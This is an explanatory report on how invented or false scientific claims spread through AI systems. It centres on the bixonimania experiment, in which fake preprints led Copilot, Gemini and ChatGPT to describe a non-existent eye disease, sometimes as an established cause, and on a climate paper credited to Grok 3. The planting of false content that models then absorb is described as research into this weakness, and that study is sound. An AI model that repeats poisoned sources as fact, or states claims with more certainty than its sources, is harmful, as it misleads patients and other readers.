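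Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she had left clues a human reader could hardly miss. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser". The authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and credited part of their funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The methods section of the second preprint describes the participants as "fifty made-up individuals".

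Even without the jokes, a careful reader could have rejected the trial on scientific grounds:

- The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. Blue light is at roughly 450 to 495.
- Skin types "Q and Z" react most strongly, but the Fitzpatrick scale of skin types runs from I to VI.
- The exposed group rated its pigmentation at 7 out of 10 before the trial began, and the control group rated its own at 4, so the two groups were not comparable.
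- Three of the nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles. Two of these are dated 2023, before the team had released the word.

The mechanism itself is less absurd. The preprint attributes the disease to light stimulating the cells that make pigment, and visible light can darken skin under some conditions. Someone who checked only whether light can affect pigment cells would have found support for that step. The crudest fault is that the disease doesn't exist, and its existence was the part of the claim readers were most likely to take for granted.

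### How the chatbots repeated it

Nature reported on the experiment in April 2026. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on that report, Microsoft's Copilot was already calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about blue light and discoloured eyelids.

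The second kind of question is more worrying because a patient who has never heard of bixonimania could ask it. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

The claim also became more certain as it spread, though not in a straight line.

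| Date | Where | Wording about blue light |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint | "a potential link" |
| April 2024 | Gemini | "caused by excessive exposure to blue light" |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint, opening of the abstract | "hypothesized to be linked" |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint, end of the abstract | "a causative role" |
| 27 November 2024 | Article in the journal Cureus | "linked to blue light exposure" |

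Gemini's answer was more definite than the only preprint available that month. The blog posts may have used stronger wording, so this doesn't prove that Gemini itself turned a possible link into a cause. The same shift occurs in the second preprint's abstract, where the link is a hypothesis at the start and a cause by the end.

The chatbots probably picked up the disease from live web searches, because their answers came within weeks of the first blog post, and training and releasing a model usually takes months. Osmanovic Thunström mentions this route, but her explanation centres on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use as training data. The route affects how quickly the error can be corrected, because a search tool can stop using a page as soon as someone withdraws it, whereas a trained model keeps what it learned until its developer changes it.

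She had expected some kind of filter to stop the preprints, and thought there were too few blog posts to matter. The preprints' professional format may have helped them get through. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* quotes a researcher named Omar, who told Nature that models hallucinate more when a text reads as if a doctor wrote it.

### How it reached a journal

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) describes 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. It appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. One sentence in the discussion calls bixonimania an "emerging form" of the condition and says research on its mechanism is under way. The paper cites the second preprint, listing its lead author's name and a title that includes the words "an RCT with an r-BS design".

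The sentence's position made it more harmful. Patients' screen time averaged 3.1 hours in mild cases, 5.3 in moderate ones and 6.6 in severe ones (p = 0.004). This is an association, and only 11 patients had severe dark circles. The study had no control group, and people who spend longer at screens may also sleep less or differ in age. Banchhor and colleagues nevertheless concluded that long screen time contributes to the condition. Their next sentence introduced bixonimania, so the invented disease seemed to explain a real correlation.

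This looks like a careless assertion. Anyone who had read the preprint's methods section would have found the made-up participants. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, suggests that some researchers use AI to find references and never open them. That may have happened here, but an ordinary search for eyelid pigmentation could also have turned up the preprint, and authors cited unread papers long before chatbots existed. The journal's reviewers also failed to catch the bad reference.

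Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made the models treat bixonimania as more real, since a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. She gave no before-and-after figures in the interview, but the effect is plausible for any system that ranks journals above preprints. By then a reader could find blog posts, two preprints, several chatbots and a journal article that all seemed to agree, though none of them was based on any real patients.

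Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. According to Futurism, the journal acted after Nature contacted it, and said in its notice that the reason was three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease".

### Later answers and ethical objections

Several AI systems began to give corrected answers after Nature's report, but this is little evidence that they would recognise the next invented disease. Bixonimania's Wikipedia article and many news reports now describe it as a hoax, so a chatbot can answer correctly by repeating them, just as it once repeated the preprints. A fair test would need a new invented disease that nobody has exposed as a hoax, which raises the ethical problem again.

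The experiment put false medical information where patients could find it. Somebody with an infected eyelid might have blamed a screen and delayed seeing a doctor. The preprints also misled the people running the server that hosted them and the researchers whose Cureus article was eventually retracted. Reuther asks whether the experimenters should have left the preprints online.

Osmanovic Thunström says that her team consulted doctors and patients to limit the damage. They chose a mild, mostly cosmetic condition whose name ends in "-mania", a suffix doctors use only in psychiatry. She also argues that the weakness was worth exposing because people with worse motives could plant false information in the same way.

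Those are good reasons for running the experiment, but weaker ones for letting it run so long. Chatbots were repeating the claim within weeks. If the team had withdrawn the preprints then, it would still have shown that chatbots could pick up an obvious fake, and patients would have faced less risk. But it would have missed the most revealing result, which was that a peer-reviewed article could cite the fake.

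### A climate paper with Grok 3 as lead author

In the bixonimania case, people wrote the false explanation and AI systems repeated it. The roles were partly reversed in *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis*, published in March 2025 in the journal *Science of Climate Change*. The paper's lead author was Grok 3, a language model from xAI. The four human authors were Jonathan Cohler, David Legates, Franklin Soon and Willie Soon. They stated that Grok 3 had written the entire manuscript under their guidance.

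The paper claims that natural processes, mostly changes in the Sun and the oceans, explain recent warming better than human carbon dioxide emissions do. One of its main arguments is that human emissions make up only 4% of the carbon entering the air each year, and that carbon dioxide does not stay there long.

The 4% is roughly right, but it leaves out what nature takes back. In recent years people have added about 11 billion tonnes of carbon to the air annually, while the amount in the air has risen by about 5 billion:

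**yearly rise = human emissions + natural emissions − natural uptake**

**5 = 11 + (natural emissions − natural uptake)**

The part in brackets must be −6, so nature removes about 6 billion tonnes more than it releases and cannot be the source of the rise.

The argument about how long carbon dioxide stays in the air rests on a confusion between single molecules and the total amount. A molecule from a power station may dissolve in the sea within a few years, but another usually leaves the sea and replaces it, so this exchange does little to reduce the total. The extra carbon dioxide takes far longer to disappear, and part of it remains for thousands of years.

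The paper's best argument concerns the Sun. It cites 27 reconstructions of past solar output, some of which closely match the warming, and notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, relied on one with little variation. Past solar output is uncertain, but choosing the reconstructions that fit the temperature record has the same weakness as reporting the best of many analyses. Other evidence also distinguishes solar warming from greenhouse warming. Satellite measurements since the late 1970s show no upward trend in solar output, although the Earth has warmed considerably. The upper atmosphere has cooled over the same period, as expected if greenhouse gases are responsible, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed it.

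Agence France-Presse reported in April 2025 that a blog post promoting the paper had drawn more than a million views. Robert Malone, a physician known for disputed claims about COVID-19, wrote the post. Supporters presented the paper as the first peer-reviewed climate research led by an AI, as if that made it neutral. The agency also found that the journal had published the paper 12 days after submission, and that the paper cites contested work by the journal's editor-in-chief, Hermann Harde. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, told the agency that the paper had as little credibility as the ones it drew on. The authors did not immediately reply to the agency's questions about the review.

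Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates research misconduct, noticed that the authors had supplied their datasets but not their prompts, so readers can't tell what they asked Grok 3 to do. A model told to criticise a theory will usually produce criticism, whatever the evidence. To support the claim of neutrality, the authors could have asked Grok 3 a neutral question about the same data several times, and then asked it to argue the opposite case. If it wrote an equally confident paper for each side, its authorship would add nothing to the evidence.

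The case doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. The human authors may well believe the paper's conclusion, and Willie Soon had argued for a large solar influence for decades. But the objections above were well known long before Grok 3 existed, so presenting the conclusion as a discovery by an impartial machine was at least careless.

### How often false mechanisms reach readers

Nobody seems to have measured how many people have received a false explanation from a chatbot. According to the headline of *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, ChatGPT diagnosed thousands of people with the condition, but the experiment provides no such count because the team tested the chatbots with its own questions. The article also reports that more than 40 million people use ChatGPT for health information, but that figure doesn't show how many of them received a false explanation.

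The million views of Malone's post come closer to measuring exposure, but they don't show how many people read the paper or believed it. By contrast, the six papers that Medicine retracted had no citations. Fabricated references are easier to count, but they are only one kind of error, and counting them doesn't show how many people read the claims attached to them.

A useful study would take a random sample of real conversations in which people asked a chatbot for a scientific explanation. Experts would mark each answer as established, untested or false, and check whether its wording conveyed that status. AI companies hold those conversations, so the study would need their cooperation and strong protection for users' privacy. It would also have to follow up some of the users to find out whether the answers changed what they did, since answers they ignored did less harm.

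### Labels, retractions and disclosure

The simplest remedy is to **label a claim with its status**, such as "untested hypothesis", but a label that appears only on the original page can get lost. The second bixonimania preprint carried the notice "This version is not peer-reviewed" at the top and a statement that its participants were made up, yet both warnings disappeared as soon as somebody summarised the claim. The label has to be part of the sentence that people copy, as in "One preprint proposes that blue light causes this", because it is harder to remove there than in a banner.

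In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Readers rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. A label describing the evidence for a claim addresses the problem more directly than one describing its origin, which also penalises true claims. However, the experiment used news headlines and did not test a label such as "untested", so the effect of such a label on scientific claims is uncertain.

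Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's preprint *Bixonimania* now has a clear **retraction notice**. Its page has "Withdrawn" at the start of the title, the date 10 April 2026, and a statement that the content was fabricated. A person or search tool that opens the page will find the warning first. But the notice appeared 23 months after the preprint, and a copy of the Cureus article saved before its retraction still presents bixonimania as real.

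People often overlook such notices. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction (*Continued use of retracted papers*, 2021). Language models can overlook them too. Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 retracted or otherwise discredited articles, 30 times each (*Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, 2025). None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

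GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a system that searches the web can do better if its developer makes it look up each source. Since 2023, the Retraction Watch database has been freely available through Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly articles. A research agent could check every reference against the database before writing and drop any claim that depended on a retracted paper. This is probably the easiest remedy to automate. The check would still have missed bixonimania for almost two years, because nothing about it had been withdrawn during that time.

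Disclosure of AI use seems to be the weakest protection against false mechanisms. Many authors don't comply. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, 2025) found that only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed using AI. Disclosure also doesn't show whether a claim is true. The climate paper named its AI on the first line, and its supporters used that to promote it. Bixonimania was a human invention, so a disclosure rule would not have identified the claim as false.

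Disclosure is more useful when it includes the prompts, the data and the number of attempts, because readers can then repeat the work or ask the AI for the opposing argument. Journals could require that record for mechanisms that matter to patients or policy. They could also ask authors to quote the passage in the cited source that supports each causal claim. Banchhor and colleagues would then have had to open the preprint they cited, whose fifty participants were made up.
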